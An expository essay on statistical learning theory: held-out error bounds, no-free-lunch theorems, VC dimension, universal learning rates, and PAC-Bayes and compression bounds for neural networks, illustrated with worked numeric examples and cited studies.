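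*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that score better. The system learns only which change, if any, was accepted, and the procedure divides the permitted chance of error among all the sequences of decisions that could have occurred. In a 200-round test on a data set of forest types, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by other evaluation methods were not real improvements, compared with 0% for this procedure. The final systems performed within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives.

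Under this procedure, the evidence needed for each change rises steeply. Suppose there are eight candidate changes per round, a 5% overall chance of error, and an even split of each comparison's error budget between accepting the change and estimating its size. In the first round, a candidate passes if it beats the current system on 11 test tasks and loses on none. In round 100, after five accepted changes, a candidate would need 69 wins and no losses.

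### Testing the algorithm that produced the classifier

If a company retrains its classifier every month, each new version needs its own held-out test, unless the company can show that its training algorithm reliably produces good classifiers. Showing that takes more data than testing a single classifier, and Luo and Barber calculate how much more for black-box tests, where the analyst can only run the algorithm.

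Suppose an algorithm learns the colours of the square perfectly from 10,000 examples unless one of them falls in a certain region of probability one millionth. If one does, the algorithm returns a classifier that is always wrong. About 1% of training sets contain such an example, so the algorithm's expected error is about 1%. An analyst with 100,000 examples has about a 90% chance of having none from this region, in which case every classifier she trains on them will look perfect. She could also invent training inputs, but a continuous space contains infinitely many, and she would not know which ones trigger the failure.

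The general limit has the same form. Suppose that, for every algorithm and data distribution, a test has at most a probability α of approving an algorithm whose expected error is τ or more. If a perfect algorithm exists and the worst classifier is always wrong, the test approves the perfect algorithm with probability at most about α/(1 − τ)^(N/n), where N is the number of available examples and n is the training-set size of interest. For α = 5%, τ = 1% and N = 10n, this limit is 5.5%, barely better than the 5% achieved by approving algorithms at random. The limit reaches 100% only when N is about 300 times n.

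Luo and Barber show that a simple test comes close to the limit. The analyst splits her data into batches of n + 1 examples. In each batch, she trains a classifier on n examples and tests it on the last one. The number of failures across batches follows a binomial distribution, so the rule of three applies, with batches in place of test points. To show that an algorithm's expected error with 10,000 training examples is below 1%, she needs about 300 batches, or 3 million examples. To show the same for one trained classifier, she needs only 300 fresh test points. More elaborate methods, such as cross-validation, which trains and tests on different splits of the same data, cannot do much better without further assumptions.

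Theorists often assume that an algorithm is stable, meaning that removing one training example rarely changes whether the resulting classifier labels a new input correctly. Luo and Barber prove that this assumption mostly does not help. The flawed algorithm in the example is very stable, because removing one training example changes the outcome only about once in a million times. In general, the limit stays the same if the analyst assumes only that the average effect of removing an example is at most 2/n, or 0.02% for 10,000 examples. If she can assume an effect much smaller than 1/n, nearly all the classifiers that the algorithm produces have about the same average error, and she can test one of them. Luo and Barber prove similar limits for deciding which of two algorithms is better.

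### One number for the whole square

Even for a single fixed classifier, the held-out bound gives no information about where the errors are. Twenty errors in one corner of the square give the same limit of 0.29% as twenty spread evenly, because the calculation uses only the number of errors. If the classifier makes no errors on the test set, the limit of 0.03% still allows a square patch with sides of 0.017 in which every answer is wrong.

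The bound on average error also does not give the chance of error at a particular input. If a user's input lay in the faulty patch, she would get a wrong answer every time she repeated the query, even though the bound held.

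## Why does no learning algorithm have an error bound that holds for every distribution?

For any learning algorithm and any number of training examples, there is a data distribution on which the algorithm will probably do badly. If the labels can follow any pattern, the examples give no information about the labels of inputs outside the sample, and the algorithm can only guess them. An error bound set before training would have to hold for every such pattern, and results called no-free-lunch theorems rule this out. A held-out test avoids this difficulty because the tester counts the errors of a classifier that has already been trained.

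### The theorem and its proof

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives the standard version of the no-free-lunch theorem. For any algorithm that learns to choose between two labels, and any sample size m smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution without label noise on which some classifier makes no errors but the algorithm can fail. Given m independent examples from that distribution, the algorithm has at least a 1/7 chance of returning a classifier with an error rate above 1/8. A different algorithm could succeed on the same distribution, for example by ignoring its data and always returning the perfect classifier.

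Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, wrote the proof in a formal language so that a computer could check every step. The proof starts with 2m equally likely inputs. There are 2^(2m) ways to colour these inputs red or blue, and each colouring gives a noiseless distribution. A sample of m examples contains at most m different inputs, so at least half of the 2m inputs are missing from it.

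For any missing input v, each colouring can be paired with the one that differs from it only at v. Both colourings produce the same training examples, so the algorithm returns the same classifier for both, and that classifier misclassifies v under exactly one of them. The error at v, averaged over all colourings, is therefore 1/2, and the same is true of every other missing input. Missing inputs make up at least half of the total, so the algorithm's error, averaged over colourings and samples, is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

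On at least one colouring, the algorithm's expected error is at least as large as the average over all colourings, so it is 1/4 or more. To turn this expected value into a probability, let q be the chance that the error on that colouring exceeds 1/8. The error is at most 1 when that happens and at most 1/8 otherwise, so its expected value is at most q + (1 − q)/8. Since the expected value is at least 1/4, q must be at least 1/7.

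The problem is worse than these constants suggest. With 10,000 draws from 20,000 equally likely inputs, about 61% of the inputs never appear, and the average error over all colourings is at least 30%. The errors on the missing inputs behave like more than 10,000 coin tosses, so for a typical colouring the error is almost certain to exceed 1/8. With a million inputs, a sample of the same size misses 99% of them, and the average error is at least 49.5%. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states the general result that, for any fixed sample size, one can construct a distribution on which a given rule does hardly better than random guessing.

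### From separate points to a continuous space

The proof puts all the probability on 2m exact inputs. Hirata's version holds for every m when the input space is infinite, but the bad distribution still puts all its probability on isolated points. Someone who knows that real inputs are spread over a continuum might therefore hope that the theorem does not apply to those inputs.

*Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) rules out this exception by replacing the 2m points with 2m equally long intervals on the line from 0 to 1. Inputs are uniform on the line, and each interval has a single colour. The m examples fall in at most m of the intervals. Two colourings that differ only on an interval without examples produce the same training data, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

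In the unit square, the same construction uses 20,000 equal cells, each entirely red or entirely blue. Ten thousand uniform training points land in about 7,900 of them. Even an algorithm given the input distribution and the exact position of every cell would have to guess the colours of the other 12,100. Averaged over all possible colourings, it would mislabel at least 30% of inputs.

A tester would notice this failure, because the classifier would make about 3,000 mistakes on 10,000 fresh points, whereas she could easily miss the small patch of errors in the two-worlds argument. The distribution rules out only a guarantee made before training, because nobody can say at that stage whether the labels will follow such a pattern.

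Requiring the labelling rule to come from a smooth function does not help if the requirement sets no limit on how quickly the function can change. A smooth score can be positive in the red cells and negative in the blue ones, and cross zero within a very thin strip along each border. Rahimi and colleagues prove that, for families of functions that can approximate any labelling rule as closely as one likes, no sample size is large enough for every distribution.

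### Which classes of rules are learnable?

A PAC guarantee requires one sample size that works for every distribution. For any sample size m, the construction with 2m cells gives a distribution on which the learner's error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, or about 14%. So no number of examples is enough to learn every labelling rule on an infinite input space with an error of at most 1/8 and a failure probability of 10%. The class of all such rules is therefore not PAC learnable.

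Smaller classes can be learnable, depending on a number called the VC dimension, after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For the upright rectangles from the first section, it is 4. If four points sit at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond, then for any subset of them, some rectangle contains exactly that subset. This fails for any five points, because a rectangle that contains the highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost points also contains any remaining one.

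Sutherland (2025) shows in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* that the proof needs only a set of 2m points that the class can label in every possible way. The theorem therefore applies to any class whose VC dimension is at least 2m, even if the algorithm is randomized and built on the correct assumption that the true rule belongs to the class. A class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite, in which case the VC dimension limits the number of examples required.

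A finite VC dimension V also sets a minimum on that number. The class can label some set of V points in every possible way. If V − 1 of those points have probability 1/n each and the last one has the rest, a sample of n examples misses each rare point with probability about 1/e, or 37%. On average over the labellings, the algorithm mislabels half of the rare points missing from its sample, so its expected error on the worst labelling is at least about (V − 1)/(2en). Linear classifiers on 100 numerical features have V = 101, so with 10,000 examples this bound is about 0.18%, even though the labels are noiseless and a perfect linear classifier exists.

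Devroye and Lugosi use this kind of construction in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* (1995) to improve the known lower bounds on sample size. To guarantee an error of at most ε with 95% confidence on every distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly, any algorithm needs at least (V − 1)/(12ε) examples. For linear classifiers with 100 features and an error of 1%, that is 833 examples, compared with about 300 fresh examples to test one finished classifier.

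An algorithm needs many more examples if even the best rule in the class makes errors. Devroye and Lugosi consider inputs whose labels are red slightly more or slightly less than half the time, so an algorithm needs many examples of the same input to learn which colour is more common. If the best rule is wrong on 10% of inputs, any algorithm needs at least about 400 examples to come within 1 percentage point of it at 95% confidence, whatever the VC dimension. Coming within 0.1 points takes at least 40,000. Ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many examples here, but only ten times as many in the noiseless formula.

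### A distribution that stays hard

In all these results, the bad distribution depends on the sample size. An algorithm that fails on 20,000 cells with 10,000 examples might do very well on the same cells with a million. The results therefore do not rule out a weaker guarantee, that on any one distribution the error will fall towards the Bayes error at some known rate, even a very slow one.

Devroye (1982), in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error*, proves that for any learning rule and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is one fixed distribution on which the rule's error after n examples exceeds the Bayes error by more than the nth term, for infinitely many n. For example, if a developer promises that a rule will come within 1/log₁₀(n) of the Bayes error after n examples, there is a distribution on which the rule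 will break that promise at infinitely many sample sizes. This is true even though the promise is very weak, allowing an excess of 10 percentage points after ten billion examples.

The missing mass, which is the probability that lies in regions without a training point, explains how one distribution can do this. The square can be divided into infinitely many cells whose probabilities decrease so slowly that the missing mass is still substantial after any number of examples. If coin flips decide the colours of the cells, any algorithm will on average be wrong on half of the missing mass. The cell probabilities can be chosen to make the missing mass fall as slowly as one likes, and one can then show that a single colouring is bad at infinitely many sample sizes. Devroye concludes that any result on how fast a rule approaches the Bayes error must use assumptions about the distribution.

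### Why some rules still succeed on every distribution eventually

In 1977 Charles Stone proved that some learning rules approach the Bayes error on every distribution as the number of examples grows, a property called universal consistency. One such rule takes a vote among the k training points nearest to the new input, where k grows with the sample but its share of the sample shrinks to zero. This theorem seems to contradict the claim that no learning algorithm has an error bound that holds for every distribution.

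The two results are compatible because Stone's theorem fixes the distribution and then lets the sample grow without limit, while the no-free-lunch theorem fixes the sample size first and lets the distribution depend on it, as *Statistical Learning Theory* also points out. On the grid of 20,000 cells, a million examples put about 50 points in each cell, and a nearest-neighbour vote errs only near the borders. But on a grid of two million cells, any algorithm given a million examples is again wrong about 30% of the time or more, averaged over colourings. A developer who knows only that her rule is universally consistent can't tell which of these situations she is in, so she can't state a limit on its error.

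In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) study what lies between these results. They criticise the PAC model for letting the worst distribution change with the sample size, when in practice the source of the data stays the same as a developer collects more. They instead study how fast the expected error can fall on each fixed distribution if the constants in the bound may depend on that distribution. They assume that the class contains rules whose error on that distribution is arbitrarily close to zero.

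"A Theory of Universal Learning" finds only three possible learning rates, apart from trivial classes of one or two rules. The error can fall exponentially, in proportion to 1/n, or arbitrarily slowly. Any finite class gives exponential decay. For thresholds on the real line, which label every number above some cutoff red, the error can fall in proportion to 1/n but no faster. For the class of all labelling rules on a continuous space, it can fall arbitrarily slowly, which agrees with Devroye's theorem.

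To tell the groups apart, Bousquet and colleagues look at sequences of yes-or-no questions about the labels. Exponential decay is impossible if the questions can continue forever and every sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. This can happen when the cutoff lies between 0 and 1, because each answer halves the interval where it can lie but leaves infinitely many candidates. If inputs and cutoffs must be positive whole numbers, a single answer of "red" leaves finitely many cutoffs, so the questions must eventually end. A similar test with growing batches of points identifies the classes whose error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

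A class can even have error that decays exponentially on every distribution without being PAC learnable. One example uses infinitely many boxes, where box k contains k possible inputs, and each rule in the class colours some inputs in one box red and everything else blue. The rules include every possible colouring of each box, so the class has infinite VC dimension. But if all inputs come from box k with equal probability, a sample of n examples misses a share of about e^(−n/k) of them, which falls exponentially as n grows. With 10,000 examples, the error averaged over colourings is about 30% for a box of 20,000 inputs and nearly 50% for a box of two million. The decay is exponential in both cases, but a developer who doesn't know k can't say how many examples are needed to make the error small.

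*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends this theory to noisy labels and measures how far the error exceeds that of the best rule in the class. For finite classes, this excess error can still fall exponentially with the number of examples, n. For infinite classes, the best possible rate is almost exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the class. These results show which algorithms make the best use of additional data, but they do not give an error bound for 10,000 examples, because the constants still depend on the unknown distribution.

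### Averaging over every possible world

In his no-free-lunch theorem from the 1990s, David Wolpert proved that all algorithms are equally good when we average over every possible labelling rule. This differs from the textbook theorem, which shows that every algorithm fails on some distribution where another would succeed.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose an algorithm has seen six kinds and must predict whether each of the other two is tasty. There are four possible outcomes. Whatever the algorithm predicts, it is right about both kinds in one case, right about one in two cases, and wrong about both in one case. Averaged over the four cases, every algorithm's error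 on the unseen kinds is therefore 1/2.

Wolpert counts errors only on inputs outside the training set, while most learning theorists count them on all inputs. The two error rates are equal when no single input has positive probability, because the training set then has probability zero. His theorem differs from the worst-case version by giving equal weight to all labelling rules. He concluded that choosing the candidate with the best cross-validation score has no more justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the one with the worst.

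Critics soon objected to the equal weights. If every labelling of the unseen bowls is equally likely, no number of tasted bowls gives any information about the others. Learning is impossible under that assumption, which is why all algorithms perform equally badly. Wolpert replied that other weightings could just as easily favour one algorithm as another, and that anyone who defends a particular algorithm must justify the weighting that favours it. He also wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms perform equally well in practice.

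Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics conceded too much by trying to show that the real world has a more favourable weighting. In their view, Wolpert needed to justify the equal weights, because his conclusion depends on them and he gave no good reason for them. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible worlds in this way. Their objection seems logically right to me, but it doesn't affect the worst-case theorem, whose proof averages over colourings only to show that a bad one exists.

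### What the theorems mean in practice

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no algorithm can succeed everywhere using data alone, but they point out that many standard methods also take a hypothesis class or other model that a person chooses for the task. One such method picks the rule in its class with the fewest training errors. For any class with a finite VC dimension, theorists can prove that this method comes close to the best rule in the class, given enough data. They cannot prove the same for a method that picks the rule with the most training errors. The guarantee is relative to the model, but it is enough to show that minimizing training errors is more sensible than maximizing them.

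This argument does not show that the chosen class suits the task. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) makes the same distinction and holds that there is no absolute justification for any particular model. As with the agnostic guarantee for rectangles, the error can still be large if every rule in the class fits badly. To promise a small error before training, a developer must therefore also know that some rule in the class has a small error, which the theory does not establish.

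A small VC dimension doesn't mean that the rules in a class are simple. Sutherland notes that the VC dimension stays the same if we flip every rule's labels on one fixed set of points. Suppose each rule labels the points of a square by whether they fall inside some rectangle, and we flip those labels on an arbitrary fine speckle. The resulting rules look absurd, but their VC dimension is still 4, the same as for plain rectangles. VC dimension measures how much the rules in a class can differ from one another, not whether people would consider them simple.

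Sutherland discusses a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues that uses a related worst-case result about computing time to argue that engineers cannot build human-like AI in the near future. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that result implies that every fast learning algorithm fails on some distributions. Sutherland points out that it does not show that the distribution of human-like behaviour is one of them.

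In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real tasks are very different from the random labellings in Wolpert's average. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all random labellings are incompressible. Of all the ways to colour 10,000 points red or blue, fewer than one in 10^29 can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the list of colours.

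Unlike random labels, real labels can often be compressed. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of image collections and several data tables, given the inputs. The compressed labels, network and code together often took far less space than the plain list of labels, which practically rules out that the labels were random. The researchers also rearranged tables on subjects such as airline delays into images. Networks designed for computer vision learned these well, although the tables had no spatial structure. Language models, including some with random weights, also assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones. The researchers conclude that real data and neural networks both tend towards simplicity, which lets one kind of model work on many tasks.

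One error bound holds for every distribution without contradicting the no-free-lunch theorem, because it is not always small. It adds to the training error a margin that grows with the length of the classifier's description. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a 100-bit description. But a classifier that fits 10,000 random labels perfectly needs about 10,000 bits, so its margin is about 59 points, which is worse than guessing. The bound is small only if the labels have a short description, and nobody can guarantee that before seeing them.

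The evidence for shared structure comes from existing data sets, so expecting the same structure in a new task means inferring future cases from past ones. Goldblum and colleagues begin their paper with David Hume's question of how anyone can justify such inferences without circularity. Sterkenburg and Grünwald had earlier called it highly implausible that machine learning relies on a general assumption about the world. They think each application rests on local assumptions about its subject, which people can examine and dispute one at a time. On either view, the success of neural networks is compatible with the theorems, and the reason to expect that success on the next task is empirical.

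Knowing that real labels have short descriptions would not rule out the faulty patch in the two-worlds argument either. If the patch is one of 10,000 cells in a regular grid, a program for the flawed world needs only about 13 extra bits to identify the cell, plus a short instruction to swap the colours there.

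## What do PAC and related training-data bounds guarantee for neural networks?

The standard PAC bounds guarantee nothing about most neural networks, because their limit on the average error is above 100%. Newer bounds depend on the network that training produced, and on easy image datasets they can lower the limit to a few percent, which is still several times the measured error. All these bounds are computed from the training examples, so they must account for training having chosen the classifier to fit those examples.

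### Counting the candidates

The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a useful bound for the class of all labelling rules, but not for a smaller hypothesis class fixed in advance. A class is PAC learnable if, for each error level ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size m at which a learner has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution. In the draft textbook *Machine Learning*, Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz derive such an m for any finite class that contains a perfect rule.

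The learner returns any rule that labels all m training examples correctly, and it fails if that rule's average error is above ε. Call every rule with an error above ε bad. One particular bad rule labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The learner can fail only if at least one bad rule does this. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so for a class of |H| rules the chance of failure is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives

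ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With a single rule, ln|H| is zero and the formula reduces to the rule of three for a held-out test. With more rules, the ln|H| term accounts for choosing among them after seeing the data.

Suppose a learner picks an upright rectangle in the unit square and stores its four edges as 64-bit numbers. There are at most 2^256 such rectangles, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 177. If the chosen rectangle fits 10,000 training points perfectly, its average error is at most (177 + 3)/10,000, or 1.8%, at 95% confidence. Making no errors on 10,000 held-out points would give a bound of 0.03% at the same confidence. Ben-David and Shalev-Shwartz mention the class of all C++ programs of up to a billion bits, which is finite and therefore PAC learnable. By the training-data formula, guaranteeing an error of at most 1% for that class would take about 69 billion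 examples.

If no rule in the class is perfect, the analyst can apply Hoeffding's inequality to each rule and combine the results with a union bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's average error exceeds its training error by at most √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)). For the rectangles, this bound is 9.5 percentage points.

### A network with a million weights

A neural network computes its answers from adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. If it has a million of them, each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2^(32,000,000) such networks, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. If training finds one that fits a million examples perfectly, the formula gives an upper limit of 22.2, or 2,220%, on its average error. An error rate can't exceed 100% anyway, so this limit guarantees nothing about the network.

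An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this limit is true of every classifier, including one that is always wrong. Theorists call such a bound vacuous. The figure of 22 comes partly from replacing (1 − ε)^m with the simpler e^(−εm), but without that step the limit is still 0.9999999998. The formula gives a limit below 1 only with more than 22 million examples, and a limit of 1% requires 2.2 billion. Because a vacuous bound is compatible with any error rate, it is not evidence that the network is bad.

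### The VC bound

Counting stored bits overstates how much choice a learner has. Two rectangles that contain the same training points give the same labels on the sample, so they can count as one. *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* (Sutherland, 2025) defines the growth function of a class as the largest number of different labellings it can produce on m points. If the class has VC dimension d and m is at least d, the growth function is at most (em/d)^d. Upright rectangles have d = 4, so on 10,000 points they produce at most about 2 × 10^15 of the 2^10,000 possible labellings. This bound holds even when the edges can be any real numbers and the class is therefore infinite.

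Sutherland uses this count to limit the gap between average error and training error. On every distribution, the largest gap in the class has an expected value of at most

√(2d(ln m + 1 − ln d) / m).

For rectangles and 10,000 data points, that is 8.4 percentage points. A standard inequality adds 1.2 points to give a limit at 95% confidence, for a total of 9.6 points. This is almost the same as the margin from counting 2^256 rectangles, but it doesn't require rounding the edge positions.

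The bound covers all the rectangles at once, so it applies to whichever one the learner chooses. This property is called uniform convergence, and Sutherland shows that a class of two-label classifiers has it exactly when the class is PAC learnable.

The bound limits only the gap between training error and average error. If the colours in the square form a fine chequerboard, every rectangle has a training error near 50%, and the bound holds but guarantees only that the average error is at most 10 points higher. As with the agnostic guarantee, the limit on average error can be low only if some rule in the class fits the data.

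The guarantee needs many examples even when it only compares the learned rule with the best rule in the class. By Sutherland's theorem, about 1.8 million examples are enough to ensure, with 95% confidence, that the rectangle with the fewest training errors has an error rate within 1 percentage point of the best rectangle's.

Neural networks usually have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of weights (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017, *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*). Dziugaite and Roy used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image. For images of that size, a first layer of only 72 units has 72 × 784 = 56,448 weights, more than the number of images. The networks they studied had between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights, and the best known upper limits on their VC dimensions ranged from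 26 million to 187 million. When the VC dimension exceeds the sample size, the class may be able to produce all 2^m labellings, and the limit on the gap becomes √(2 ln 2), or about 118 percentage points.

### Networks that fit random labels

A large class might still behave like a small one if training used only a fraction of its capacity. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with Inception, an image classifier with 1.6 million weights. They first trained it on the CIFAR-10 images with their true labels, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 86% on the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one of the ten classes and trained the same design again with the same settings. It again reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.8% on the test images, about what guessing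 would give.

Training on random labels took only slightly longer. On ImageNet, where each of about a million images received one of 1,000 labels at random, a network fitted 95% of the labels. A network also achieved a perfect fit when random pixels replaced the images. When only some of the labels were random, the network still fitted them all, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

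Images with random labels also form a data distribution, and on it the gap between average error and training error was about 90 percentage points. A bound that holds for every distribution and depends only on the class and the sample size must therefore allow a gap of about 90 points. The same bound applies to the network trained on true labels, so it cannot explain why that network's gap was only 14 points.

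Rademacher complexity, a common alternative to the VC dimension, fails for the same reason, because it measures how well a class can fit random labels on a given sample. Zhang and colleagues also reject explanations based on uniform stability, which limits how much replacing any one training example can change the result. Uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, not the labels, so it can't distinguish the two runs.

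Engineers often add regularization, restrictions meant to discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. This helped, but it didn't account for the difference. With a weight penalty and randomly cropped images, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 86% to 89%. On ImageNet, a network with regularization still fitted about 90% of the random labels. But one smaller network, AlexNet, failed to fit random labels when the researchers penalized its weights.

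*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the reply that the set of rules a network effectively uses is simple. If it were, the network could not have fitted the random labels, and its high average error would have shown up as high training error. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct points in d dimensions. For 10,000 points in the square, 20,002 weights are enough.

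An analyst could still try to count only the networks that training produces from real data. In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that even this can fail. In one of their examples, inputs lie on two concentric spheres in a high-dimensional space, and each input's label is the sphere it lies on. A large network learned to tell the spheres apart with few errors on new points. Nagarajan and Kolter then moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match. The moved points were as likely as any fresh sample, but the network misclassified them.

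In this example, a network trained on any one training set fails on a second, equally likely training set, even though its average error is small. A uniform bound applied to the second set must cover this network along with all the others that training could have produced, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between error on the set and average error. The argument applies to bounds that limit the gap in both directions, because the network does worse on the second set than on average.

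### Sharing the risk unequally

The union bound still works if the failure probability δ is divided unequally among the rules. An analyst can give each rule h a share P(h) of δ, as long as she sets the shares before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1. A rule with no training errors then has an average error of at most (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / m. The earlier bound based on description length gives larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions. The bound still holds if the shares are chosen poorly, but it is looser.

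One exact setting of a million weights can have only a minute share, but small changes to the weights often leave a network's answers almost unchanged. PAC-Bayes bounds use this by limiting the error of a randomized network, which draws its weights afresh from a distribution Q each time it classifies an input. The cost now depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far Q is from a distribution P chosen before training. If a wide range of weights works well, Q can be wide, and the divergence is smaller. One simple version of the bound is

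average error ≤ training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1))),

where both errors are averages over Q.

Dziugaite and Roy trained networks to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. They centred P on the random initial weights and searched for the Q that gave the lowest limit. For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144, equivalent to about 7,400 bits. Storing the weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits. With a slightly tighter version of the formula, the limit on the average error was 16.1% at 96.5% confidence, and the randomized network's test error was 3.4%.

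For the largest network, with five times as many weights, the limit rose only to 22.3%. When Dziugaite and Roy trained a network on random labels, the divergence rose to about 201,000 and the bound became vacuous. PAC-Bayes therefore distinguishes the true-label run from the random-label run, which a VC bound can't do. The limits apply to the randomized networks, not to the original ones, whose test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%.

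### Compression

A classifier also has a short description if it can be rebuilt from a few of its training examples. Suppose the learner always returns the smallest rectangle around the red points. Four training points, one on each edge, determine that rectangle. The other 9,996 work like a held-out set, except that the learner could have chosen any of about 4 × 10^14 groups of four. The natural logarithm of that number is about 33.7, so if the rectangle fits the other points perfectly, its average error is at most (33.7 + 3)/9,996, or 0.37%. The earlier bound, based on counting 64-bit edges, was 1.8%.

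*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) dates the idea to 1986 and also traces a second approach, which compresses the weights. Since 2019, researchers have tightened these weight-based bounds by training networks along only a few directions in weight space and rounding the result. The bound then applies to the compressed network, which may make more errors than the original.

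Bazinet and colleagues extend such bounds to an uncompressed network. They train a second classifier, the surrogate, that has a good error bound, and compare the two on fresh unlabelled inputs. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. The original's average error is therefore at most the surrogate's average error plus the probability of disagreement, and the exact binomial limit applies to that probability.

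The table compares their limits, at 99% confidence, with the earlier ones. The test errors are for the networks that the bounds cover. Pick-To-Learn builds its surrogate from selected training examples, and ResNet18 is a widely used image classifier.

| Source | Data and network | Method | Limit | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST in two groups, randomized, 471,000 weights | PAC-Bayes | 16.1% | 3.4% |
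| Dziugaite and Roy | The same, 2.4 million weights | PAC-Bayes | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST, ten digits, convolutional network | Random subset | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| | | Weight compression | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| | | Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| | | PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Random subset | 17.4% | 5.8% |
| | | PAC-Bayes | 28.1% | 5.8% |
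| | | Weight compression | 35.1% | 5.8% |
| | | Pick-To-Learn | 57.1% | 5.8% |

These bounds are much tighter than those from older methods. A bound based on the size of the weights exceeded 100 million percent error on MNIST, and one based on dividing up the input space gave 91% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 90% error rate of random guessing.

The best results, however, rely heavily on held-out data. The random-subset method trains the surrogate on a random part of the labelled data and tests it on the rest. The PAC-Bayes and weight-compression surrogates also start from a network trained on part of the data, and the bound uses only the remainder. On CIFAR-10, the first part was 50% to 70% of the training set. The PAC-Bayes divergence was only 1.6, and the compressed changes to the weights took up about 30 bytes. Bazinet and colleagues note that the compressed model improved only marginally,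 if at all, after the first stage. These bounds for CIFAR-10 are therefore close to held-out tests of a network trained on part of the data.

The same approach can give error bounds for language models, because an analyst can start from a pretrained model and count only what later training changed. Bazinet and colleagues obtained error bounds below 50% for two small language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses the changes that training on automatically checked answers makes to a language model. The starting model must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound.

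### What the bounds add to a held-out test

A held-out test gives a much tighter bound on the error rate of one finished network. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement and deliberately ignored the labels. If they had used those labels to test ResNet18 directly, an error rate of 5.8% would have given an upper limit of about 6.5% at 99% confidence, compared with 17.4% for their best method. On MNIST, the limit would have been about 0.7% instead of 1.8%.

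Training-data bounds let a developer train on every labelled example, which matters most when labels are scarce. But the resulting limit on error can be worse than the one she would get by holding some examples out for testing. Suppose she has only 200 labelled points in the square. If she fits the smallest rectangle to all of them, the rectangle may be better, but the compression bound only limits its error to about 11%. If she fits it to 100 points and it makes no errors on the other 100, the limit is 3%.

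Many of these bounds also hold for every candidate network at once, so a developer can compare any number of networks and choose the one with the lowest bound. Reusing a held-out set, by contrast, requires a correction for each choice. Dziugaite and Roy minimized such a bound during training.

Comparing two networks on unlabelled data is also useful after a held-out test. Suppose the test limits a classifier's average error to 0.03%, and a smaller copy of the classifier is then made. If the copy gives the same answers as the original on 10,000 fresh unlabelled inputs, its average error is at most 0.06%, at 90% confidence because either limit could fail. Bazinet and colleagues compared language models with versions that store each weight in 4 bits, and their upper limit on the disagreement was about 2% for the best of these.

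Theorists want these bounds mainly to explain why networks work on new inputs. A held-out test can show that a network's error is low, but not which property of the network or the data makes it low. Dziugaite and Roy hypothesize that ordinary training finds good weights only where a large region of nearby weights is almost as good. In support of this, they found such regions for true labels but not for random ones. They also acknowledge that a bound limiting the error to 16% only partly explains an error of 3%.

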